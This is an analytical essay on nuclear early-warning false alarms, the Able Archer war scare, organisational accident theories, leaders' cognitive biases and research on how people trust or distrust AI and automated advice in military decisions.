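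However, the account of a vicious circle depends heavily on Gordievsky's word, and parts of the record don't fit it well. The surviving monthly reports, which date from 1986 onwards, are fairly sober, and one correctly describes a NATO nuclear exercise as an exercise. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, remembered RYAN as window dressing, with regular reports that nobody was planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Jones, of the National Security Archive, thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than the extracts Gordievsky published. For instance, officers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. No monthly report from 1983 has come to light, so nobody can check what Moscow was receiving from RYAN when tension was at its height.

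### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders took it for cover for a real attack and considered striking first. The exercise had new features that could have looked threatening. The National Security Archive lists an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on flights that kept radio silence, new procedures for releasing the weapons, and slips of the tongue in which people called bomber flights "strikes". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Soviet air forces went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, recommended doing nothing in response, a decision that the President's Foreign Intelligence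 Advisory Board later called "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes nearly all of this using archives from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and that nobody would have contemplated a pre-emptive strike based on it. Similar exercises took place every year, and Warsaw Pact observers knew what to expect. He also finds, as the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes, that the alert of East German and Polish forces, which others had linked to the exercise, ended before the exercise began. In July 1981 Andropov had told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one, and that they were seeking superiority so they could declare checkmate without fighting.

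There are also documents suggesting that the Soviet fears were genuine. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Andropov told the KGB that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, along with Politburo-level warnings about NATO exercises that autumn. Fischer's study for the CIA (1997) had already judged the fears genuine. He later conceded that Gordievsky's cables had mesmerised him, but he still thought the leaders were afraid.

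There is good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an American attack in these years, to different degrees. The evidence that they thought Able Archer was the attack is much weaker, and the evidence that RYAN made them think so is weaker still. Torigian sees a warning in how the near-miss story spread. When the American government declassified the PFIAB report in 2015, readers took it as confirmation of Gordievsky's account, although the board had worked without Soviet archives and had said that the depth of Soviet concern during the exercise was hard to gauge.

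American warning work had its own failures. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the 1984 intelligence estimates were overconfident in dismissing the war scare. Double agents had noticed that Warsaw Pact services were changing what they collected, but nobody connected this with the official American list of warning signs. In some double-agent operations, US agencies had passed those services material that they could read as plans for a first strike.

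### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two theories from the study of organisations offer explanations for records like this. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. He called it tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little chance to intervene. In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident that no individual could have prevented. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new ways for the parts to interact.

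A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became the high-reliability school, whose members think an organisation can learn to run a complex system safely. They attribute the good record to leaders who put safety first, backups for both equipment and people, constant training, and authority that passes in an emergency to whoever knows most. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

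Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear operations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion. But he found many more close calls than the high-reliability school would predict, and the safety measures themselves caused some of them. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. One of its tasks was to watch the warning radar there, so that SAC could tell whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. If the bomber had crashed onto the radar, SAC would have lost contact with both at once, as it would have in an attack.

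Sagan read the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents. In 1979, test software interacted with the live display in a way nobody had planned, and the false picture reached several headquarters at once. He also criticised officials for blaming a chip or a person who loaded the wrong tape, because this let them avoid asking whether the design was at fault. Carter's Pentagon would have answered that the design had worked, since Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the president that "human safeguards" left no chance of any irreversible step.

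Brown's argument was good, because somebody recognized every one of these alarms as false, usually within minutes, by checking other sensors or using common sense. The system was tightly coupled only up to the precautions, which crews could reverse. Any further step required a human decision. High-reliability theorists can fairly count each detected false alarm as a success, and Sagan's evidence cannot prove them wrong, because the accident that would do so has not happened.

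The unbroken record is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because an organisation that failed to catch almost half of its serious false alarms would still have about a 5% chance of catching five in a row. A hundred caught alarms would be much stronger evidence, suggesting a failure rate below about 3%. There were certainly many more than five false alarms, but most were minor and the full list is secret. Circumstances also helped officers recognise some alarms as false. Officers doubted the 1960 alarm partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and Petrov doubted his because a real attack would have been larger. During a war between nuclear powers, the enemy's leader would probably be in a bunker, and an officer might expect an attack of only a few missiles. Sagan made a similar point about the 1979 and 1980 alarms, arguing that officers could have done more in response if there had been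 tension with Moscow or a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment.

### What carries over to AI

AI would sit between the sensors and the officers, where the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose, and it might help there. Agahi notes that technical faults caused several past false alarms, and software that detects faulty equipment could have shortened some of them. An ordinary program that compared outgoing messages with the sensor data would have caught the false 2s in the messages of June 1980.

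Automation could erode warning officers' skills. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automation usually takes over the easy part of a job and leaves people the hard part, with less practice at it. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested this with sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom flew by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Warning officers' work is mostly mental. They get practice from rocket launches and sensor faults that turn out to be harmless, and software that filtered these out would leave them only the ambiguous cases. The comparison with pilots is imperfect because warning crews can train on simulated attacks every week, but those exercises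 would have to include cases where the system is wrong.

Procedures can also turn a warning system's output into an action before anyone has judged it. SAC's rule did this with bombers, and RYAN did it with reports. If an AI system supplied a probability and the procedure tied the duty officers' confidence level to it, the software would in practice determine when to wake the president, although an officer would still make the announcement.

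A doubter's power to stop the process depends partly on rank and rules. NORAD's officers had to state how confident they were, so doubting a warning was part of their job. The KGB's officers abroad had no such task, and even Wolf, who headed a whole service, could only attach a note. An officer who wants to overrule a machine also needs evidence, which in 1979 and 1980 was the raw sensor data. If software merged the satellite and radar readings into a single judgement and officers no longer saw the originals, they would have only intuition to set against a system that had been right thousands of times, and people tend to rely on such systems more than they should (automation bias). After the war scare, the PFIAB recommended that in grave and uncertain cases analysts present a few full explanations of the evidence, each with rough odds and an estimate of the danger of wrongly rejecting it.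 Software could present its output in the same way.

The check that most often exposed false alarms was a second source, but this works only if the sources fail independently. In 1979 several headquarters saw the same false attack, but their screens all drew on one computer system, so their agreement added no confirmation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If they are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of their false alarms come from a shared cause, it will happen about once in 27 years.

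Having separate teams build warning systems does not guarantee that the systems will fail independently, either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. In a million test cases, most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Two AI systems trained on the same simulated attacks could be more prone to shared mistakes than those programs were, even if one used satellite data and the other used radar data.

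## Which errors of judgment do new technologies feed in leaders?

Deterrence depends on leaders' judgment, and nobody can check that judgment the way Cold War officers could check a doubtful missile warning, by comparing one sensor with another. In the theory that Thomas Schelling and other American strategists developed in the early nuclear decades, the threat of retaliation can work on leaders who aren't wise or kind, but only if they weigh costs against gains and want to survive.

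The strategists knew that real people don't always choose rationally. According to the roundtable's *Introduction*, the usual assumption was that these lapses were small and random, but later psychology found them large and systematic. Systematic errors push in the same direction each time, so they don't tend to cancel out over many decisions as random errors do.

In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) calls the assumptions behind deterrence dubious at best, although she allows that the belief in rational leaders may be accurate most of the time. She imagines a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness, who might not mind everyone else dying too, and a leader who does not believe the other side could retaliate. The second leader could be selfish, calm and keen to survive, and still not be deterred.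 A bias can therefore be dangerous without making a leader irrational, if it distorts the leader's estimate of the consequences of an attack. A new weapon can give the leader a reason to make that mistake.

McDermott uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, effortless thinking that runs on feelings (System 1) and slow, deliberate analysis (System 2). Fast thinking works well for most of life but fails with statistics, unfamiliar problems and distant consequences, all of which occur in a nuclear crisis. She compares it to the human taste for sugar, which helped people when food was scarce and harms them now. She singles out four biases.

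### Overconfidence and the planning fallacy

Overconfidence means being more confident than accurate. A student who expects a perfect mark and gets 90% is overconfident, even though 90% is a good mark. People find it easier to think of reasons why they are right than why they might be wrong, and they often get too little feedback to correct this. Weather forecasters are good at predicting tomorrow's rain because they find out the next day whether they were right. They do worse with hurricanes, which are rarer, and nuclear crises are much rarer than hurricanes.

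In a 2006 wargame experiment by McDermott, Dominic Johnson and others, more overconfident players were more likely to attack, and the pattern was stronger among men. McDermott also cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Friedman of about 2,000 national security officials as evidence that professionals share the bias. Those officials are closer to the people in the nuclear chain of command than the subjects of most of the psychology research she uses.

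Slight overconfidence can make a first strike look much more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose an enemy has fifty mobile missiles and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all fifty is about 8%, so the attacker should expect retaliation. But if the attacker's staff believe the chance for each missile is 99%, they will put the chance of destroying all fifty at about 60%.

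McDermott thinks new technology encourages overconfidence because nobody yet knows how well it works, which leaves its supporters free to be optimistic. Her example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose early promoters treated its engine and clutch problems as worth the risk. Crashes killed more than sixty people. If two rivals both believe that their technology is superior, at least one of them is wrong, and each is more willing to fight. She also grants that confidence can be useful, because a confident leader attracts allies and bluffs convincingly, which can make an enemy back down without a fight.

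The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long a task will take and what it will cost. In experiments by Roger Buehler and colleagues, people did this for their own tasks but not for other people's. They focused on their plans for their own work and paid too little attention to how long similar jobs had taken. McDermott gives Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine as a military example, saying he expected to finish it in three days.

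This bias has more effect on how a leader gets into a losing war and starts to consider nuclear weapons than on how a leader responds to a missile warning. A government that expects a short conventional war has little reason to plan for what it will do if it starts to lose. New weapons can make a short war look more plausible because the evidence for it comes from plans and demonstrations, and there is no record of similar campaigns to check.

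Planning errors also affect defences. In another article in the roundtable, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin gives the example of a team that promises a $175 billion missile defence for the whole continental United States in three years, although earlier programmes ran billions over budget and some never delivered. An American president who believed that date might take risks because of it, while a rival who believed it might feel that time was running out.

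### The illusion of validity and the prominence effect

The illusion of validity is people's tendency to overestimate how well they can predict something from the data they have, especially if the data fit a coherent story. The standard example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the job interview. Interviewers remain sure of their impressions of candidates even when they know the research showing that such impressions predict performance poorly.

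In 1989, Scott Plous found that people judged a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO to be more likely than a nuclear war in general. That is impossible, because any war that fits the first description also fits the second. The detailed version felt more likely because it included a cause. In a crisis, an adviser with a vivid account of how the enemy's moves fit together could persuade a president for the same reason. Leaders can also build such stories from their own encounters. In late 2025, Donald Trump said that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan did not worry him, and cited his great relationship with Xi Jinping. McDermott treats this as a classic case of trusting personal impressions over evidence, though the remark may equally have been diplomacy.

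McDermott applies the bias mainly to how advocates sell a technology and how politicians describe an enemy's. It seems to apply at least as well to software that merges patchy reports into one assessment. An analyst who writes up five contradictory reports has to notice that they conflict, but a reader of the merged version may see a consistent picture and feel surer than the analyst would have. McDermott goes further and says that AI "simply replicates human errors at scale". Her main evidence is a 2022 study in which robots acted on malignant stereotypes, a very different setting from missile warning.

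The prominence effect comes from the need to justify a decision. When values conflict, people tend to decide by the one that is easiest to defend, which for a national leader is usually the safety of the country's own citizens. Foreign deaths may then count for very little, even to a leader who sincerely cares about them. McDermott adds that after an attack the wish for vengeance could lead to retaliation before anyone has considered the full consequences. Less time to decide would make this worse.

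Fear of new technologies can distort leaders' judgment. Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people judge risks to be greater if they are unfamiliar or evoke dread. Cars kill many people every year but frighten few, while cyber attacks and AI are unfamiliar. If a threat involves a technology that few voters understand, a leader can more easily present an attack as self-defence, and may also believe that it is.

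The psychology behind these four biases is well established for the kinds of people psychologists usually study. McDermott extends it to nuclear leaders through examples she chose after the event, and none of them is a leader who predicted correctly. Her main example is also ambiguous. Putin badly misjudged Ukraine, and in autumn 2022 the Biden administration seriously feared that he would use a nuclear weapon there, but he did not. Outsiders don't know why. Deterrence may survive a great deal of bad judgment because the consequences of nuclear war are so severe that even a poor estimate of them is enough to deter a leader. McDermott answers that past success guarantees nothing as more states, and more rulers with few restraints, acquire the weapons.

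### Rulers who choose loyal advisers

Political scientists call a regime personalist if power rests more with one individual than with a party, an army or other institutions. McDermott argues that the leaders of such regimes are more exposed to all four biases. They don't have to convince a coalition, so they have less need for slow thinking. They rose to power by trusting their instincts, so they keep trusting them. They choose advisers more for loyalty than for competence, so the people who understand a new technology may be absent, or afraid to say what the ruler doesn't want to hear.

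The claim about advisers is plausible, but she gives no source for it. The nearest support comes from two works she cites for related points. Jessica Weeks (2012) found that civilian authoritarian regimes whose elites could hold the leader to account were no more warlike than democracies. Personalist rulers, who face no such check, were more inclined to start conflicts. Stephen Peter Rosen argued in *War and Human Nature* that tyrants are prone to overconfidence because exaggerated confidence helped them win power. Neither work tests whether loyal advisers lead to worse decisions about technology, let alone about nuclear weapons.

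The contrast between personalist regimes and democracies is also weaker for nuclear decisions than for most others. An American president can order a launch without asking anyone's opinion, and can avoid disagreement in slower decisions too. Jimmy Carter was far from a personalist ruler, but McDermott herself describes how he grew tired of Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's opposition to the failed 1980 mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran, and held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance would be away.

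### Believing what a weapon is said to do

In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) treats excessive optimism about technology as a pattern of error in its own right, defining it as a tendency to ignore or play down information that would moderate claims of future success. In *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast about the article, he said this happens because nobody has the new technology yet, so its supporters can describe it without the difficulties.

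American officials have often expected too much of new weapons. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of defending against ballistic missiles. The United States eventually opened one missile defence site, in 1975, and closed it within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun, then gave up in 2021 because the barrels wore out too quickly and ships could not supply enough power. A former Air Force secretary suggested that a laser carried on a Boeing 747 might be as important as the atomic bomb and the microchip, but the Pentagon put the aircraft into storage in 2011.

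Psychology explains part of this. People tend to ask whether they can believe welcome information, but whether they must believe unwelcome information. Lin adds more organisational reasons. The American military values a can-do attitude, and a RAND report on a cancelled Army programme that had cost at least $19 billion found that managers had felt obliged to stay positive instead of dwelling on problems. A manager who is candid about a weapon's faults may also lose the budget to a rival. So a leader who hears that a weapon works cannot easily tell whether the people saying so believe it or need the leader to believe it.

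Lin describes the fallacy of the last move, the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the enemy will have no answer. Lin's clearest nuclear example is the missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States deployed such missiles in the early 1970s, when policymakers assumed that no one would match American skill in miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviet Union soon had its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads.

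Both countries could now hope to destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of their own. This was worse than a lost advantage because it gave each a reason to fire first in a crisis. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for every silo it destroys. A missile with ten warheads could destroy five silos, even with two warheads aimed at each. Optimism had changed the situation that later leaders would face, whatever their own biases.

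AI is harder to fit into this pattern because it has so many uses, and Lin wants to judge it case by case. In one test, an experimental program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles had been trained on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When shown several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, and it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. The program was overconfident as defined above, and an overconfident commander could not have seen this from its output.

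Lin counts among the successes software that uses machine learning to process data from the infrared warning satellites. He says it is already in use and greatly increases the satellites' sensitivity, whereas Agahi described AI for early warning as still mostly a plan. Greater sensitivity helps only if the software also gets better at telling missiles from other sources of heat.

Lin chose several of his cases because they failed, and he acknowledges that people also underestimate new technologies. In 1977, for example, government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not formally shown that they needed it. He concludes that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. His evidence also concerns what the Pentagon bought, and no president in these cases took a nuclear risk because of a sales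 pitch. Still, sales pitches could shape the force plans and briefings that a leader uses in a crisis, as well as the enemy's fears.

### A simulated crisis in three rounds

The European Leadership Network tried to observe such biases in a group. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop with participants from the network's programme for younger leaders, including strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia. They worked with an early prototype of a "digital twin", a software model of a real system, in this case the setting in which leaders handle a nuclear crisis.

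Each group went through the same crisis three times. In the first round they had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion, with no disruptive technology. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of that and, before the group deliberated, added automatic warnings at points where bias might enter the decision. The warnings contained no recommendations. Afterwards the groups compared the three rounds and discussed where they thought bias had entered.

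Participants in the simulation named seven biases, some of which showed up before it started. One was the illusion of control, the belief that a government can precisely raise and lower the level of a conflict. People said things like "we know where the red lines are". They thought leaders might be tempted to make bolder moves if an AI tool estimated a low chance of war.

Two of the biases concern how each side sees the other. Inherent bad faith is the assumption that an adversary is always deceiving. When the organisers asked about cooperative gestures, participants soon mentioned the Russian tradition of military deception. They also cited Able Archer, although the evidence that Soviet leaders mistook that exercise for an attack is weak. The peaceful defensive image is the belief that one's own military moves are plainly defensive but the same moves by the other side are aggressive. Participants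 described this problem clearly but still felt sure that an adversary would recognise their side's good intentions.

Perceptual bias here means filling gaps in the evidence with existing beliefs. Overconfidence appeared more as quiet trust in doctrine, equipment and the adversary's rationality than as bravado. Few participants expected one failure to set off others.

Worst-case thinking means acting on the most dangerous interpretation because missing a real attack seems unbearable. If a leader thinks ignoring a real attack would be nine times as bad as responding to a false one, it makes sense to respond once the chance of a real attack passes 10%. If the two errors look equally bad, the threshold is 50%. They may well be close to equally bad, since responding to a false alarm with nuclear weapons would start a nuclear war. Participants did not regard worst-case thinking as irrational, and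 one spoke of "strategic pessimism", but they left open how to distinguish it from paranoia.

The seventh heading, interpersonal bias, covered groupthink and deference. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to agree too early and discourage doubts. The psychologist Irving Janis made the idea famous in 1972 with a study of American foreign policy failures, including John F. Kennedy's attempt to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In the workshop, participants deferred to whoever spoke with confidence or seemed to have technical expertise, even though nobody held any rank over the others. Some groups argued openly, but many participants agreed that objecting feels risky once a provisional consensus has formed. They recalled staff in military and intelligence organisations who told their superiors what they thought the superiors wanted to hear. In a real command centre, with real ranks and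 only minutes to decide, the pressure to agree would presumably be stronger.

Groups in the simulation tended to set aside the AI tool's output when it contradicted their view and took it as support when it matched. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. Hardly anyone asked what the model assumed or how they would spot an error in it, and graphs and confidence intervals made its output look rigorous. Participants also thought that such a tool could expose hidden assumptions, for instance by showing how uncertain a forecast was or by suggesting alternatives. Pogrebna and Paul therefore call AI a "bias modulator", which can strengthen or weaken a bias depending on how people use it. Their conclusion is more cautious than McDermott's view that AI repeats human errors, and experiments on trust in machine advice give a better test of both.

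The workshop is suggestive, but it cannot show much about cause and effect. The organisers invited the participants, who then reported on their own thinking, and people are poor at noticing their own biases. Several participants were experts who already knew the literature on bias, so their list of seven was bound to resemble it. There was no control group, and every group played the same crisis in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice rather than the warnings. Pogrebna and Paul also don't report results by round or the number of participants. The AI tool was meant to provoke discussion, so reactions to it can't show how officers would treat a system they had trained on for years.

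### Support for a nuclear strike

Survey experiments have the controls the workshop lacked, but they test members of the public rather than leaders. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, including McDermott (2026), surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, then chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. The researchers randomly varied how many American soldiers would die if the war went on, and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

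Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8%, when the article gave no figure for American deaths, to 50% when it gave 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike even when only 100 American lives were at stake. Below 8,000 American deaths, support differed little whether the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. The results also fit the protective motive of the prominence effect, since people responded strongly to deaths among "our troops" and weakly to a twentyfold increase in deaths among foreigners.

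The researchers also asked about eight attitudes they regard as punitive, including support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more of these attitudes were roughly five times as likely to choose a strike as those who held one or none. These attitudes accounted for most of the gap between the parties. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but among highly punitive people the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. Only 45 Democrats were highly punitive, however. Some of the eight items, such as gun rights and closing the southern border, are also common conservative positions, so the scale may measure more than a wish to punish. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To ‘use or not to use’ nuclear weapons?*, likewise found that Americans' reasoning about such choices was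 related to their gender, party and punitive attitudes.

Women were more willing than men to use the bomb in all ten surveys where respondents read how many Americans would otherwise die and that the bomb would save them all. When respondents read about political opposition to the war but not about deaths, men were more willing. The researchers infer that the women cared more about protecting the troops, which suggests that a protective attitude can raise support for a nuclear strike.

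Later in the survey, everyone saw both bombs side by side. The hypothesis was that 100,000 deaths would look acceptable next to 2 million. Overall support for a strike rose among people who had first seen only the larger bomb, but that need not be a bias, since someone who thinks 2 million deaths are too many and 100,000 are tolerable would be consistent in changing their answer. The people who had first seen the smaller bomb are a better test, and their overall support barely moved, from 31.6% to 32.2%. The effect would matter a good deal if it were real, because a president's briefing sets out several strikes with estimated civilian deaths for each. Software that prepared the list could make one strike look moderate by placing it beside deadlier ones, even if nobody intended this.

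### From the public to the president

Leaders' minds work like everyone else's, and some leaders hold strongly punitive views. But leaders also have intelligence reports, staff, time to prepare and responsibility for the result, while people who answer online surveys for a small payment have little at stake. The way leaders are selected might make their judgment worse than the public's, if Rosen is right about confidence. Their judgment might also be better, since a career in government teaches some people caution.

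Public attitudes could still affect leaders indirectly, by making a strike seem politically safe. Koch and Wells (2021) found that Americans were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the decision was the president's and not their own, according to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative. Public opinion might therefore not restrain a president. Policymakers also tend to assume that allies would strongly disapprove of nuclear use, but Schwartz (2024) argues that they are wrong. He cites people's preference for their own side and research showing that people often see violence as morally right.

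History gives reason to doubt that the surveys predict what leaders would do. About 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War and about 58,000 in Vietnam, and no president used a nuclear weapon in either war, although up to half of the survey participants chose the bomb at such death tolls. Harry Truman used it in 1945, in the dilemma on which the Iran scenario is modelled, but no other country had nuclear weapons then. Presidents during Korea and Vietnam had to consider the Soviet arsenal, among many other things. Koch and Wells found that support for a strike fell when they explicitly told people about the risk of nuclear retaliation. The Iran scenario leaves that risk out, so it can measure how people weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives but can't show whether fear of retaliation would stop them from choosing a strike.

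## Do people trust machine advice too much or too little?

Fear of retaliation can keep a leader from striking first, but it does less to restrain one who believes enemy missiles are already in the air, and that belief may come to depend on software.

People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two forms of it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission by acting on wrong advice. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

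In missile warning, an officer who overlooks an attack because the screen shows no warning makes an error of omission, and one who treats a false alarm as real makes an error of commission. An officer with algorithm aversion might dismiss a true alarm. Errors of commission could start a nuclear war by mistake. The other two mistakes would leave a government less time to respond to a real attack, which matters less if its submarines can still retaliate.

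All of these definitions depend on how accurate the machine is. Someone who follows a system that is right 99% of the time is not biased just because they followed it on a day it was wrong. So an accident alone can't prove bias, although people often cite accidents as proof.

### Two shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, which fire radar-guided missiles from the ground, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. These practices would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which nobody has time to check each target. But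 in thirty days the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

People could have stopped at least some of these mistakes. In some of the incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Patriot battery was in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person has to give the order to fire, and that person confirmed the wrong identification. Governments call this arrangement a human in the loop. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which encouraged operators to trust it, and critics said that the operators' training consisted of rote drills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied.

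It isn't clear that the operators were psychologically biased, since they did roughly what the Army had taught them and had little other information. Friendly aircraft carry transponders, radio devices that answer a coded query, but these performed very poorly. The batteries' links to other radars were also weak, and the Defense Science Board wrote that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". Teaching operators about automation bias would not have fixed the transponders or the procedure the Army taught.

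Writers on automation often pair Patriot with an opposite case, in which a crew seems to have trusted its machine too little. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship had AEGIS, a combat system that combines radar, displays and missile control. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

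The official inquiry supports only part of this. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the sensor data were accurate and that the crew misread the altitude. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out in his endorsement that nobody had ever claimed AEGIS could identify types of aircraft, which was the crew's job.

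The crew misidentified the airliner because of a stray signal. An operator picked up a military transponder code and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. The code came from a plane on the ground at the same airfield, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. AEGIS had also detected the airliner's civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both, so the officer in charge of air defence accepted the military one. A sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the airliner, which was running late. Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, and three others agreed, but it was above 13,000 feet and had been climbing. The captain heard the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

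The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airfield, so the crew expected an attack and seem to have read ambiguous signals as signs of one. That looks less like distrust of a computer than like a bias described in the previous section, filling gaps in the evidence with existing beliefs. The chairman thought the captain would probably have fired even without the mistakes, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and did not answer warnings. The Pentagon had an interest in clearing the captain, so this opinion deserves less weight than the inquiry's reconstruction of the data.

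### An experiment in nine countries

Experiments can separate these causes better than accidents can, because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used a short list of features to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with some features hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

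In most rounds, a "team member" then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser's description did not predict its accuracy.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The main finding was that their response to AI advice varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how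 much they understand. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too readily, and people who know a lot can tell when to check it.

The curve is fairly shallow, and AI background explains very little of who changed their answers. Three-quarters of the participants scored less than a third of the maximum on the scale, so the drop at the top comes from a small minority. Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the least AI background corrected a wrong answer in only about half of their changes, and in the rest they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of changes were corrections. People who understood AI followed it less and also chose better when to follow it.

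The curve peaks near the average participant's score. Senior officials may well be near the peak too if they use AI tools every day but have never studied how such tools fail, though nobody has measured this.

Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But a human analyst with extensive training was the most persuasive adviser overall, and changed participants' answers about 24% of the time regardless of their skill. A president would hear a machine's assessment from a general, and if the general doesn't say where it came from, the president may trust it as much as an experienced human's judgment.

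Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that people increasingly see AI systems as human because the systems write so fluently, and therefore expect them to seek the truth and weigh their recommendations. They expect this to deepen the deference that automation bias already causes when governments decide whether to go to war. They do not test this argument, though the persuasiveness of the trained analyst gives it a little indirect support.

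### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a reasonable stand-in because aircraft identification is a job for junior personnel. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment* (2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

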